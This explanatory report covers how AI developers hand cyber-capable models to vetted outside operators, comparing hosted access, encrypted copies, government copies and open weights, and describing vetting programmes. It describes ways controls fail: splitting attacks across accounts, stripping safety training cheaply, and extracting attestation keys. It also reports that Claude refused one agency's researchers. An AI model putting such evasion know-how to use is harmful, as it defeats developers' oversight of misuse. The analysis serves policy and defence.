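# Handing AI Models and Agents to Outside Operators: Vetting, Monitoring and Recall

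## What is handed over, to whom, and why in a hurry

Companies that train advanced AI models usually release them to the public. Sometimes a company instead gives a new model only to selected outside organisations, because the model could do serious damage in the wrong hands and those organisations have an urgent use for it. Project Glasswing is a large and well-documented case. On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that it had trained Claude Mythos Preview, a model it judged better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. It did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists the launch partners that received it, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions over 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software.

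Anthropic wanted the people responsible for the most widely used software to have Mythos Preview before anyone hostile had its equivalent, so that they could fix flaws before attackers used them. Any large program contains mistakes, and some of them let an outsider crash the machine or take it over. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had sat for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the effort. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* points out that selective access also lets a company earn money from a model it considers too dangerous to sell openly, and organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic to be let in.

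It is harder to say how much the early access achieved. By June 2026 Anthropic had counted more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws found by its partners. A social-media post embedded in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian news report, summarises a paper that compares 13 firms that had early access with two other groups. The 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws when measured against 267 Chinese technology firms, which could not join, and about 40% more when measured against 26 large non-Chinese firms. Anthropic chose the 13, so some of that 40% may reflect the kind of firm it chose rather than the early access.

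### Models, copies and agents

A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Anyone who holds them unencrypted can run and alter the model without anything more from the developer (the company that trained the model and decides who may have it). A recipient is an outside organisation or person that the developer gives a copy of the model or access to it.

Glasswing's recipients got hosted access. In this arrangement, the weights stay on servers run by the developer or a cloud company, and the recipient sends requests and receives answers over a network. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview this way through its own service and those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Open weights are the opposite arrangement, in which the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. An encrypted copy falls between the two, because it sits on the recipient's own hardware but is readable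 only inside a protected part of the processor.

A model by itself only produces output such as text. To do security work, it needs tools such as a browser or a command line. An agent is a model connected to tools so that it can act over many steps. The model outputs a command, a program runs it and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats, sometimes for hours.

A bank with hosted access to a model can still run the agent on its own machines. The weights sit in a data centre elsewhere, while the agent's commands execute inside the bank's network, with whatever passwords and internet connections the bank has given it. This makes the bank an outside operator, meaning a recipient that runs the model or agent itself in an environment the developer does not manage. The developer can read the text that passes through its servers, but cannot tell from that text alone whether the agent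 is running on a sealed test computer or one that can reach somebody else's network.

### How long the head start lasts

Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* argued in spring 2026 that restricting release "only buys time", because other companies would build similar models and Chinese developers had repeatedly caught up within months. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) also estimates that many other AI companies will have models of the same class in 6 to 12 months, and could release them without safeguards against misuse.

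That is a forecast by an interested party. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones, whose weights stay private, but only on cyber tasks. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, AISI ran two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, through the tests it had given to closed models. It then looked for the closed model with about the same results and counted the months between the two release dates.

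One set of tests had 70 short tasks, ranging from exercises for a technically literate beginner to problems for a specialist with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier in February. The other set consisted of simulated company networks. In one of them, The Last Ones, an agent must complete 32 steps across some 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far on this network as Claude Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. These two gaps give the estimated lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in the institute's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025.

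The estimate has limits. It fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse in The Last Ones than a seven-month-old model that was itself behind the best of its time. AISI used only a few simulated networks, without active defenders, and it did not tune the open models for best performance, so it may have slightly understated what they can do. Most important for Glasswing, the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched all predate Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI had seen, and AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat them. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, called GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". That is compatible with a short lag, because being a few months behind can mean a large gap in capability when the leading models have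 just improved sharply.

Later estimates of the lag vary. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, describe an index of cyber capability on which the best open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3, scored 160, still below the 165 of Mythos Preview, which had been announced more than six months earlier. They put the lag at six to seven months but caution that some scores rest on only a few tests. The Decoder reports that in a joint British and American test, Kimi K3, another open-weight model, was far behind the leading US models at developing exploits. Mediafax reports a smaller gap in a test by the company Vals on two simulated company networks, where DeepSeek met 73% of the goals and a restricted OpenAI model about 81%. On general capability rather than cyber skill, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found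 Kimi K3.1 Pro only 64 days behind when its weights came out in November. A developer that needs a planning figure could reasonably assume a lag of six months but prepare for one of four.

Even six months is less than it sounds, because finding flaws is now the quick part. Anthropic describes the bottleneck as verifying, disclosing and patching what the models find, and Just Security notes that organisations have long taken weeks to months to install a patch once it exists. Suppose the lag is four months, about 17 weeks. If the developer spends four weeks on vetting and issuing access, and users need eight weeks to install the patches, five weeks remain for all the work in between. (Only the four months come from a measurement; the rest is illustrative.)

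A published fix can help attackers by showing where the flaw was. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the update. Defenders may have to race attackers even when they find a flaw first. On 21 October 2026, the PHP Foundation announced two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs on around 70% of websites. Two security groups had found them with AI models and reported them properly. But details then leaked before a patch was out, and volunteers had to finish the repair in public view while attempted attacks rose from thousands to millions, according to the head of the network company Cloudflare. Sundararajan adds in *Black October* that the first patch did not cover older versions of PHP.

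Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, doubts that the danger was ever as great as the hurry implies. A few weeks before the PHP episode, he argued that if Mythos Preview had leaked as open weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more incidents but no step change. His evidence was GLM-5.3, which he thinks reached the level of Mythos Preview and whose weights had been public for over a month with little visible harm. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stands by this after October but says he is nervous about it. His distinction between flaws and harm is sound, because an attacker using the Firefox exploit still has to get the victim to visit a prepared website. His argument from GLM-5.3 is less convincing, because Epoch's index puts that model below Mythos Preview, and a month with little visible harm is weak evidence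 about slow-moving intrusions. If Lambert is right, a developer can spend another month on vetting without depriving defenders of time they need.

A developer faces this decision more than once. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI opened GPT-6 Cyber to a few customers it had already vetted in November 2026 and planned to widen access within weeks. The model specialises in finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had by then announced that Glasswing's members would move into a standing programme with three access tiers. An access tier is a level of capability, or of reduced refusals, that requires a matching level of verification.

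### Three questions about control

A developer controls a model in outside hands to the extent that it knows who has the model, can see what they do with it, and can stop them. Publishing the weights permanently gives up all three. AISI lists detecting misuse, controlling access and withdrawing the model among the options a developer then loses. A developer that doesn't publish the weights can still have some of these abilities without the others. For example, if it ships an encrypted copy to a known company for use on a disconnected network, it knows exactly who has the model but may see nothing of what happens there.

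An example helps show how speed and scale affect each. Suppose 250 organisations apply for a developer's new model and the developer admits 200. Each has 50 users, and each user makes 100 requests a day, for a total of 10,000 people and one million requests a day. These figures are illustrative throughout, though Glasswing reached about 200 organisations with its June expansion. Anthropic foresees a much larger need, from hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers.

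**Who has it?** A developer that gives itself four weeks to decide 250 applications must settle twelve or thirteen each working day. It approves organisations, but the people using the model are 10,000 employees and contractors, most of whom it has never dealt with. They change jobs and share logins. A recipient may also pass access or a copy to someone the developer did not approve (onward transfer), and outsiders can get in through a supplier, as at least one group did with Mythos Preview. To keep track, the developer needs a register of every recipient, key, copy and running agent, with a responsible person for each. If a copy leaks, the register helps only if the developer can tell whose copy it was, which requires a fingerprint, a hidden, testable mark in the model.

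At one minute per request, reading a single day's traffic would take about 16,700 hours, a full day's work for some 2,100 people. A classifier, a smaller AI system that flags or blocks dangerous requests and outputs, therefore does most of the reading. Cyber work is hard for classifiers because a request to find a flaw in order to fix it can look just like a request to find one in order to exploit it. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards robust enough to release such a model generally.

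Counting requests also understates the activity, since one instruction can start an agent on a very long job. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, broke into a hardened simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra lasted 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, so the result is weak evidence about a well-guarded company, but it does show how much work an agent can do from a single objective. If such an agent runs on the recipient's machines, the developer also needs to know what those machines are. Attestation, a signed report from the hardware stating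 which software it is running, can provide part of the answer.

Revocation means ending a recipient's ability to use a model. With hosted access, the developer can refuse further requests, provided it knows which keys belong to whom and which agents are still running. If 200 organisations hold encrypted copies, revocation depends on protections inside machines the developer doesn't own. If a recipient holds an unencrypted copy, the developer has no technical way to revoke it. Haste can make revocation harder even with hosted access. If the developer saves time by issuing one shared key to a hospital's 50 users and one of them misuses the model, it must either leave that user connected or also cut off the other 49, who may be in the middle of repairing the hospital's systems.

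## Choosing between hosted access, encrypted copies and open weights

A developer can make a model available to outsiders in five main ways. It can offer hosted access through its own servers or through a cloud marketplace, where a company such as Amazon sells the use of many developers' models. It can also provide an encrypted copy, put a copy on a government network with no internet connection, or release open weights. The table shows the usual arrangement for each, although a contract can change some entries. Prompts are the requests users send to the model.

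| Form | Who sees the prompts | Who can change the model | Who can revoke it | What a thief gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own servers | The developer | The developer | The developer | With a stolen login, use of the model until someone closes the account |
| Cloud marketplace | The cloud company, the developer or both | The developer, by supplying new versions | Whoever runs the servers, which may not be the developer | With a stolen login, use of the model until someone closes the account |
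| Encrypted copy on the recipient's hardware | The recipient | The developer, by supplying new versions | The developer, if the copy regularly needs a new key | With a stolen disk, unreadable files; with a defeated processor, the weights |
| Copy on a disconnected government network | The government | The government, which decides which updates to install | The government | The weights, unless the developer also encrypted them |
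| Open weights | Whoever runs the copy | Anyone | Nobody | Nothing that is not already public |

A thief who breaks into the developer's own servers may also get the weights. The developer always keeps a copy, so this risk exists under every form of access except open weights, which anyone can already download. The form of access determines how many other places somebody has to guard.

### Who watches for misuse in a cloud marketplace

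Most large organisations already have an account with a cloud company, so they can use a new model from its marketplace under their existing contract, login system and budget. This saves a good deal of paperwork for a developer trying to connect 200 organisations in four weeks. Using a marketplace also puts the cloud company between the developer and the recipient. Amazon, Google and Microsoft divide the work of watching for misuse differently, even when they sell the same model.

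Anthropic's most capable models are a good test case because all three companies sell them. Claude Mythos is available only to approved partners, while Claude Fable is the same model with extra safeguards and is on general sale. Since 9 June 2026 Anthropic has required every platform to keep prompts and answers for 30 days. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question, hoping that one gets through. A system that judges each request alone and then deletes it will miss the pattern.

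Amazon's cloud division, AWS, runs the models on its Bedrock marketplace in accounts that the models' developers cannot enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. In early June, before Fable 5 arrived, AWS's checks for misuse were fully automatic. The version of its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* then in force allowed it to send developers statistics from its classifiers but no content. But customers could use Fable 5 only if they let Bedrock send their prompts and the model's answers to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people review them, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026).

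By November AWS had reversed the arrangement. Under AWS's *Data retention*, it keeps Fable traffic on its own systems for up to 30 days and gives none of the content to Anthropic. The old sharing setting still exists and still gives a customer access to Fable, but it no longer sends any content to Anthropic. AWS treats the traffic in the same way as under its new setting. The November version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* adds that automated systems examine all Fable traffic, that AWS's own staff may review whatever the classifiers flag, and that AWS may suspend a customer who breaks the rules or does not answer questions. For most OpenAI models AWS keeps only the flagged traffic. Anthropic therefore relies on AWS to recognise an attack on Bedrock, and it cannot compare the prompts there with those on its own service. An attacker who spreads a job over accounts on both has a better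 chance of going unnoticed. (AWS customers can also buy a separate product, Claude Platform on AWS, for which Anthropic holds and checks the data itself.)

Google Cloud keeps logs of all prompts and responses for up to 30 days for models it designates as "Advanced AI", which include every version of Mythos, Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra. Google and the developer both run automated tools over the logs. Google's staff may read flagged prompts, question the customer and suspend its access. Customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 must also switch on sharing with Anthropic, but Anthropic tells customers that the retained data stays in Google's cloud. Both statements can be true if Anthropic's tools examine the logs there, but a recipient that must account for where its data goes should ask before assuming this.

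When customers use Claude through Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft provides the login, billing and administrative controls, while Anthropic operates the model. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, some models can run on Microsoft's machines, while others, including Fable and Mythos, run only on Anthropic's own infrastructure. In both cases, Anthropic handles the prompts and reviews what its safety systems flag. For OpenAI's models on Foundry, Microsoft runs the model and does the monitoring.

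A developer that keeps the ability to see prompts can lose some of the recipients it wants to reach. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) quotes a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, does not allow Claude through Foundry because Anthropic processes the data and Foundry offers no European data zone for it. This is one anonymous comment, but other European customers in the article raise similar objections, and banks are the kind of defender that an early-access programme is meant to reach.

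Anthropic is trying to meet these objections with a scheme that it designed with more than 100 customers and planned to introduce in phases from autumn 2026. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes how the customer can store the logs in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems search recent traffic for signs of serious misuse and send any warning to the customer, whose own staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to read any of it.

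This scheme should work well when an outsider steals a bank employee's login, because the bank wants to catch the thief. It is much weaker when the organisation itself is misusing the model, because the warning goes to the organisation under suspicion. Until the scheme starts, Anthropic's *Covered Models* lets eligible customers use Fable with no data retention. Classifiers still check each request as it arrives, but nobody can review a month of traffic for an attack spread across many requests.

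Google has accepted a similar limit for one of its own models. It sells a version of Gemini 4 Argon with fewer restrictions on cyber work, and keeps the usage logs inside the customer's environment. Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default from human review of those logs. These are probably the larger customers, which have more users someone could impersonate.

A developer should therefore agree with each marketplace on who reads the flagged prompts, what information the developer receives and who can suspend a customer, and then check again every few months. A simple test is to open an ordinary customer account on each marketplace, send prompts that the classifiers ought to flag, and note who gets in touch and how long they take.

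### How an encrypted copy works

Some recipients cannot send their data to anyone else's servers. A power company, for example, may want a model to examine its plants' control software but have rules against that software leaving the building. An encrypted copy lets the recipient run the model where the data is. The developer has to provide a file that is useless without its key and release the key only to a machine that will handle the weights properly.

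This depends on processors with a protected area that is closed even to the machine's owner. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key into each such processor at the factory and publishes the information that others need to check its signatures. The exchange then runs as follows:

1. The recipient starts the machine, and the processor measures the software that it loads. It calculates a hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters even one character of the software.
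2. The program in the protected area creates a pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to lock a message, but only that program holds the private key that unlocks it.
3. The processor puts the hash, the public key and a random number that the developer has just sent into an attestation, and signs it with its factory key.
4. The developer checks the signature, compares the hash with its list of approved programs, and looks for its random number, which shows that the attestation is new and not a recording of an old one. Large models run mainly on graphics processors, so the developer needs an attestation from those as well.
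5. If everything matches, the developer locks the key to the weights with the public key and sends it over. The protected program unlocks it, decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering requests. The disk still holds only the encrypted file.

If the recipient edits the program to save the decrypted weights to disk, or to skip a classifier that the developer built in, the program's hash changes and the developer refuses to release the key. The developer can also approve only programs with an expiring licence, so that the copy stops working unless the developer renews the licence. The recipient can keep all its prompts private.

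An attestation identifies a program but does not show that it is free of mistakes. If the approved program has a flaw that leaks the weights, every recipient's machine will pass the check and still leak them. Recipients could use the model itself to find such a flaw, since it is very good at finding them. The attestation also covers only the machine that runs the model, but an agent's commands may run on a different one.

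Encrypted copies are most vulnerable when the person trying to extract the weights can open the machine. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on recent Intel and AMD server processors. Using equipment that cost under $1,000, they intercepted traffic between the processor and its memory and recovered secret keys from the protected area, including keys for signing attestations. They also showed that this undermined the protection of Nvidia's graphics processors. Intel and AMD both treat physical attacks of this kind as out of scope for their protections.

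For a developer shipping encrypted copies, a stolen signing key is worse than data stolen from one machine. Someone with the signing key can forge an attestation that an unprotected computer is protected. Because the signature is genuine, the attestation passes the developer's check, and the developer sends that computer the key that decrypts the weights.

Some attacks do not require opening the case. In January 2026, researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, described StackWarp, a flaw in AMD processors that let someone who controlled a machine's main software interfere with a program in the protected area. AMD could fix the flaw with an update. The developer can then refuse keys to machines without the update, because the attestation also includes the version of the processor's internal software. Updates do much less against equipment attached to the memory.

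The hardware still stops a thief who takes only the disk, and an employee who can copy files but not take a server apart. A developer can strengthen this protection by recording the identity of each approved processor, so that a signing key taken from any other machine is useless, and by requiring the recipient to keep the servers in a guarded data centre run by someone else. But if the recipient has the machine to itself for months, has skilled engineers and wants the weights, the developer should assume the recipient can get them.

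The number of copies also matters, because one loss is enough to put the model in circulation and small risks at each site add up quickly. Suppose each of the 200 recipients in the illustrative example has an encrypted copy and, independently of the others, a 1 in 200 chance of losing control of the weights in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (199/200)^200, or about 63%. With ten copies, it is about 5%. The 1 in 200 figure is invented, and nobody has good data on the real risk.

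### Copies on disconnected government networks

A classified military network has no connection to the developer. In a broadly similar case in 2025, OpenAI worked with Microsoft to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for scientists at three US nuclear-weapons laboratories. The best evidence about what a developer can still do after handing over a model in this way comes from a lawsuit over Anthropic's model Claude.

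Anthropic's rules for the use of Claude exclude autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon would not accept those limits in its contract. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's services, with six months to phase them out. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk under two separate statutes, according to Anthropic's brief to the appeals court in Washington (Anthropic, 2026), and the two cases ended differently.

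The government's first argument was that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour after deployment. In a March filing quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*, it told a California court that Anthropic might do this before or during a military operation if the company thought the Pentagon was crossing its red lines.

In reply, Anthropic told the appeals court in April that it has no visibility into Claude, no technical ability to control it and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon has deployed it, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon can also test each model before using it. Associated Press' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026) reports that Anthropic claimed in the same 96-page filing that it cannot manipulate Claude on classified networks.

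Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government later dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the deployed model. The government gave up a claim that would have helped its case, so Anthropic's statement is probably true, at least for this deployment.

The concession did not settle the dispute. In August Judge Rita Lin struck down one of the two designations, ruling that it was unlawful and violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority relied on a statute with a broader definition of risk, and concluded that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company has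 no further access to the model, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The court also noted that Anthropic could send updates. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists two pieces of evidence that persuaded the majority: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would break its terms of use. By November Anthropic had challenged the ruling.

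A developer that gives a government a copy of its model keeps the influence it had before delivery, because the copy will go on refusing what the developer trained it to refuse. After delivery, the developer can offer updates, but the government decides whether to install them. If the model wrongly refuses legitimate defensive work, the developer may not find out unless someone on the network reports it.

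In principle, a developer could give a disconnected copy an expiry date. A military customer would probably object, since the government argued in March that a model that may stop working in the middle of an operation is an unacceptable risk. A developer that wants an expiry date has to negotiate it before delivery, and some customers will refuse.

Only the party that holds the copy can remove the model, and in this case that is the government. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer.

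### The argument over open weights

Open weights make a recipient independent of the developer and its government. The argument for them became much stronger in June 2026, when the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. A hospital that had built its defences around one of these hosted models would have had to replace it at once, whereas a downloaded model would have kept working.

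Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open weights as one hedge among several, but say it is more exposed to politics than people assume. Chinese companies now make the leading open models, and a government that restricts the export of one model can also discourage the use of another. But no government can switch off a copy already on a recipient's own disk.

The second benefit of open weights is privacy. A company that asks a hosted model to examine its software sends the host a description of its own weaknesses. If it runs the model itself, that description stays on its own machines. But the most capable open models are far too large for an ordinary server's memory. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, and even at half a byte each they fill about 1.4 terabytes. A small organisation would have to rent the hardware, and could then be trusting another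 cloud company with its prompts.

Open weights also reach defenders whom no selective programme will reach. The volunteers who maintain a small but widely used piece of software may have no legal department, no company email address and no time to fill in an application, but they can download an open model the day it appears. However, the model may not be good enough. In the joint British and American test of Kimi K3, described by Woodward and Rogoyski, the model had to build attacks on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. It never managed to run code of its own choice, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not get the same results, but a vetted defender given a version that refuses less might come close.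 For now, a small defender gains more from getting into a selective programme than from downloading the best open model.

Attackers can also download an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) points out that the developer also cannot improve the safeguards in copies already downloaded. The existing safeguards may not last either. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Meta's open model Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing, and another in which about a hundred training examples were enough. Llama 2 is an old model, and newer ones may resist better, but Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks in the joint test.

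A developer's safety tests of an open-weight model apply only to the version it published. Others can retrain that version, merge it with another model or build it into an agent, and nobody has to test the result before using it. Keeping a model's weights private does not fully protect it, because researchers have also removed the safety training from a closed model through its developer's customisation service. But the developer of a closed model can notice a customer doing this and close the account.

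Publishing dangerous weights is a worse mistake than withholding harmless ones, because the developer cannot undo it. Withholding harmless weights leaves small defenders without them for some months, and the developer can correct that by publishing. This favours waiting when the developer is unsure, but only until another company publishes an equally capable model. After that, withholding this one protects nobody from that capability. Open models are a few months behind on cyber tasks, so that point may come within the year.

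### A rule for choosing

A developer can begin with the worst case, in which someone removes all the safeguards and gives the weights to a hostile group. It should estimate how much that group could then do that it cannot do already. If the answer is very little, because comparable weights are public or the model is not especially dangerous, the developer can publish the weights and let everyone benefit.

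Toh and Jain offer a more formal version of this test. They rate a system on its capability, how independently it acts, the harm possible in the field where people will use it, and its intended use and safety record. The highest rating on any of these decides who may have it, and the top tier rules out publishing the weights. Nobody has yet tried out the proposed scheme, but taking the highest rating is sensible because an average would let a low score for independence offset a very high one for breaking into computers.

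If the worst case would be serious, hosted access should be the default, and a recipient that wants a copy should have to explain why hosted access is not enough. Slow purchasing is a reason to use a marketplace, and rules about confidential records may be a reason to let the recipient hold its own logs. Data that cannot leave the recipient's premises can justify an encrypted copy if the servers are in a guarded data centre and the developer has recorded which processors may receive a key. For a disconnected network, the developer should ask whether it would trust the recipient government with the weights permanently, and should finish testing before the handover because it can fix little afterwards.

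In the illustrative example, perhaps 10 of the 200 organisations can show that they need a copy. Giving encrypted copies only to those 10, rather than to all 200, lowers the hypothetical yearly risk of a leak from 63% to 5%. The other 190 use the model over a network, where the developer, or the cloud company acting for it, can still cut off a recipient that should never have had access.

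## Vetting the organisations and people who apply

Vetting is the set of checks a developer makes before it grants access. It is better to refuse an unsuitable applicant at this stage than to cut it off later. By the time the developer notices the problem, the recipient may have learned of software flaws, and it will keep that knowledge after losing access.

A small company might apply because it does penetration testing, which means breaking into a client's systems, with the client's permission, to find weaknesses before a criminal does. The developer has to check whether the company exists and whether the applicant can speak for it. The developer also needs to know who owns the company, because an owner can order the staff to hand over their access. The company should need the model for real security work that the public version refuses to help with. It must have permission from the owner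 of each system it tests, because penetration testing without that permission is a crime. It also has to keep its access secure, or a thief with one of its logins will get the model without any vetting.

An applicant's identity, intentions and security each need separate evidence. A registration number shows that a company exists, but not whose systems it plans to attack. An applicant's security doesn't show whether it is honest, since a criminal group may have excellent security and an honest hospital almost none.

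Banks have made the first two checks for decades, under the name "know your customer". In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made banks keep records that help the government trace criminal money, and the Patriot Act of 2001 made them verify the identity of anyone opening an account. Criminals could still hide behind companies, so a Treasury rule of 2016 required banks to identify anyone who owns 25% or more of a company that opens an account. Banks also check riskier customers more closely and keep monitoring customers after they open an account. AI developers now do much the same, with stricter checks for more dangerous access. Unlike banks, they may also have to check whether a customer has permission to attack somebody else's computers.

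### OpenAI's Daybreak

Daybreak is OpenAI's programme for giving verified users models that refuse fewer security requests. It has two levels. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, such as analysing malicious software or checking that a patch works. Daybreak Red adds penetration testing and writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw), and includes models specialised for cyber work.

Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI requires them to be at least 18, pay for a plan, prove their identity and protect the account with a physical security key. The key is a small device that uses a stored secret to answer a challenge from the website. The answer works only for the genuine site, so an attacker who captures it with a fake login page can't use it to log in. Because logging in requires the device, a user can't give a friend access just by sending a password. OpenAI told existing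 users in August to have a key by 1 September 2026, and later moved the deadline to 1 October.

These checks tie an account to one real person and make the account hard to steal, but they don't establish that the person has permission to test anything. OpenAI relies on its terms for that. They allow work only on systems the user owns, operates or has explicit authorisation to test.

OpenAI reviews organisations separately and may ask about their security capabilities, the defensive work they plan and the workspace they will use. Red requires another approval with stronger verification, and GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval on top of that. Buying a large contract does not guarantee approval at any of these stages.

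OpenAI weighs factors including identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, but it does not say how much each one counts. The last factor concerns usefulness rather than safety, so a trustworthy hospital that only wants to protect itself could do worse on it than a security company with a thousand clients.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

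On 6 October 2026 Anthropic merged Project Glasswing with an older scheme that had given vetted security teams reduced safeguards on its other models. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the two had run side by side for six months. The combined Cyber Verification Program has three tiers, all of which include the Mythos models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the requirements for each tier. The table compares the three tiers with Daybreak's two levels.

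| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Main checks | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Defensive work | Individuals and organisations | For individuals, an identity check and a physical security key; for organisations, a review of their work and capabilities | Not stated |
| Daybreak Red | Authorised attacks and exploit writing | Organisations | Separate approval with stronger verification | Not stated |
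| Defense Access | Defensive work | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business verification, a description of the work, basic security controls | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks and exploit writing | Organisations, with up to 75 users | Proof of a testing record, stricter security controls, background checks on staff | Two weeks, but longer at present because of demand |
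| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, with up to 25 users | In-depth review with the US government | None |

The identity check is the most mechanical part of vetting. An individual shows a physical passport, driving licence or identity card and may have to take a live selfie. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, photocopies and digital IDs do not count, and an outside company, Persona, collects and stores the images. An organisation also supplies its legal name, address and registration number.

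Red Team Access requires much more. An in-house red team, whose members attack their own organisation's systems to test the defences, has to show that the organisation runs a serious security programme, for example with a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The team also names its leader and rough size, confirms that someone with authority approves each test beforehand, and offers proof of skill such as professional certificates, conference talks or a redacted test report. Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up in a public registry and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

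A firm that tests other companies' systems needs only one item from a shorter list, such as a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. A credit is weak evidence of skill. Glasswing partners used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), so a group with a good enough model can probably earn a credit without much skill of its own. A credit also isn't evidence of good intentions. However, Anthropic says that meeting the list does not guarantee approval, so its reviewers may look further.

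A small firm with nothing on that list can still qualify if it registered at least a year ago, publishes information about its services and employs two certified testers. It must also supply a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past year. An attacker can buy a company that is already a year old, so a client reference is more useful than the registration date, provided the reviewer finds the client's phone number independently and calls it.

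Permission is the hardest thing to check in advance, because it covers a specific target rather than everything an applicant might attack. A testing firm may have one client's permission in October and attack a different company without permission in November. Anthropic already checks that applicants control a cloud account by having them run a command that only an administrator can run. Before an agent attacks a website, a developer could require similar proof, for example by having the owner publish a code on the site, as companies that issue website security certificates already do. This would not work for a power station's control network, where the developer would need a letter from the station's operator.

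The security controls depend largely on what applicants declare, and an applicant that is careless about security may also be careless in its declarations. For Defense Access, an organisation declares that its staff log in with more than a password and that it replaces its API keys, the long passwords that programs use to reach the model, at least every seven days. For Red Team Access, it must also declare that it controls the devices and their outgoing network connections and has done background checks.

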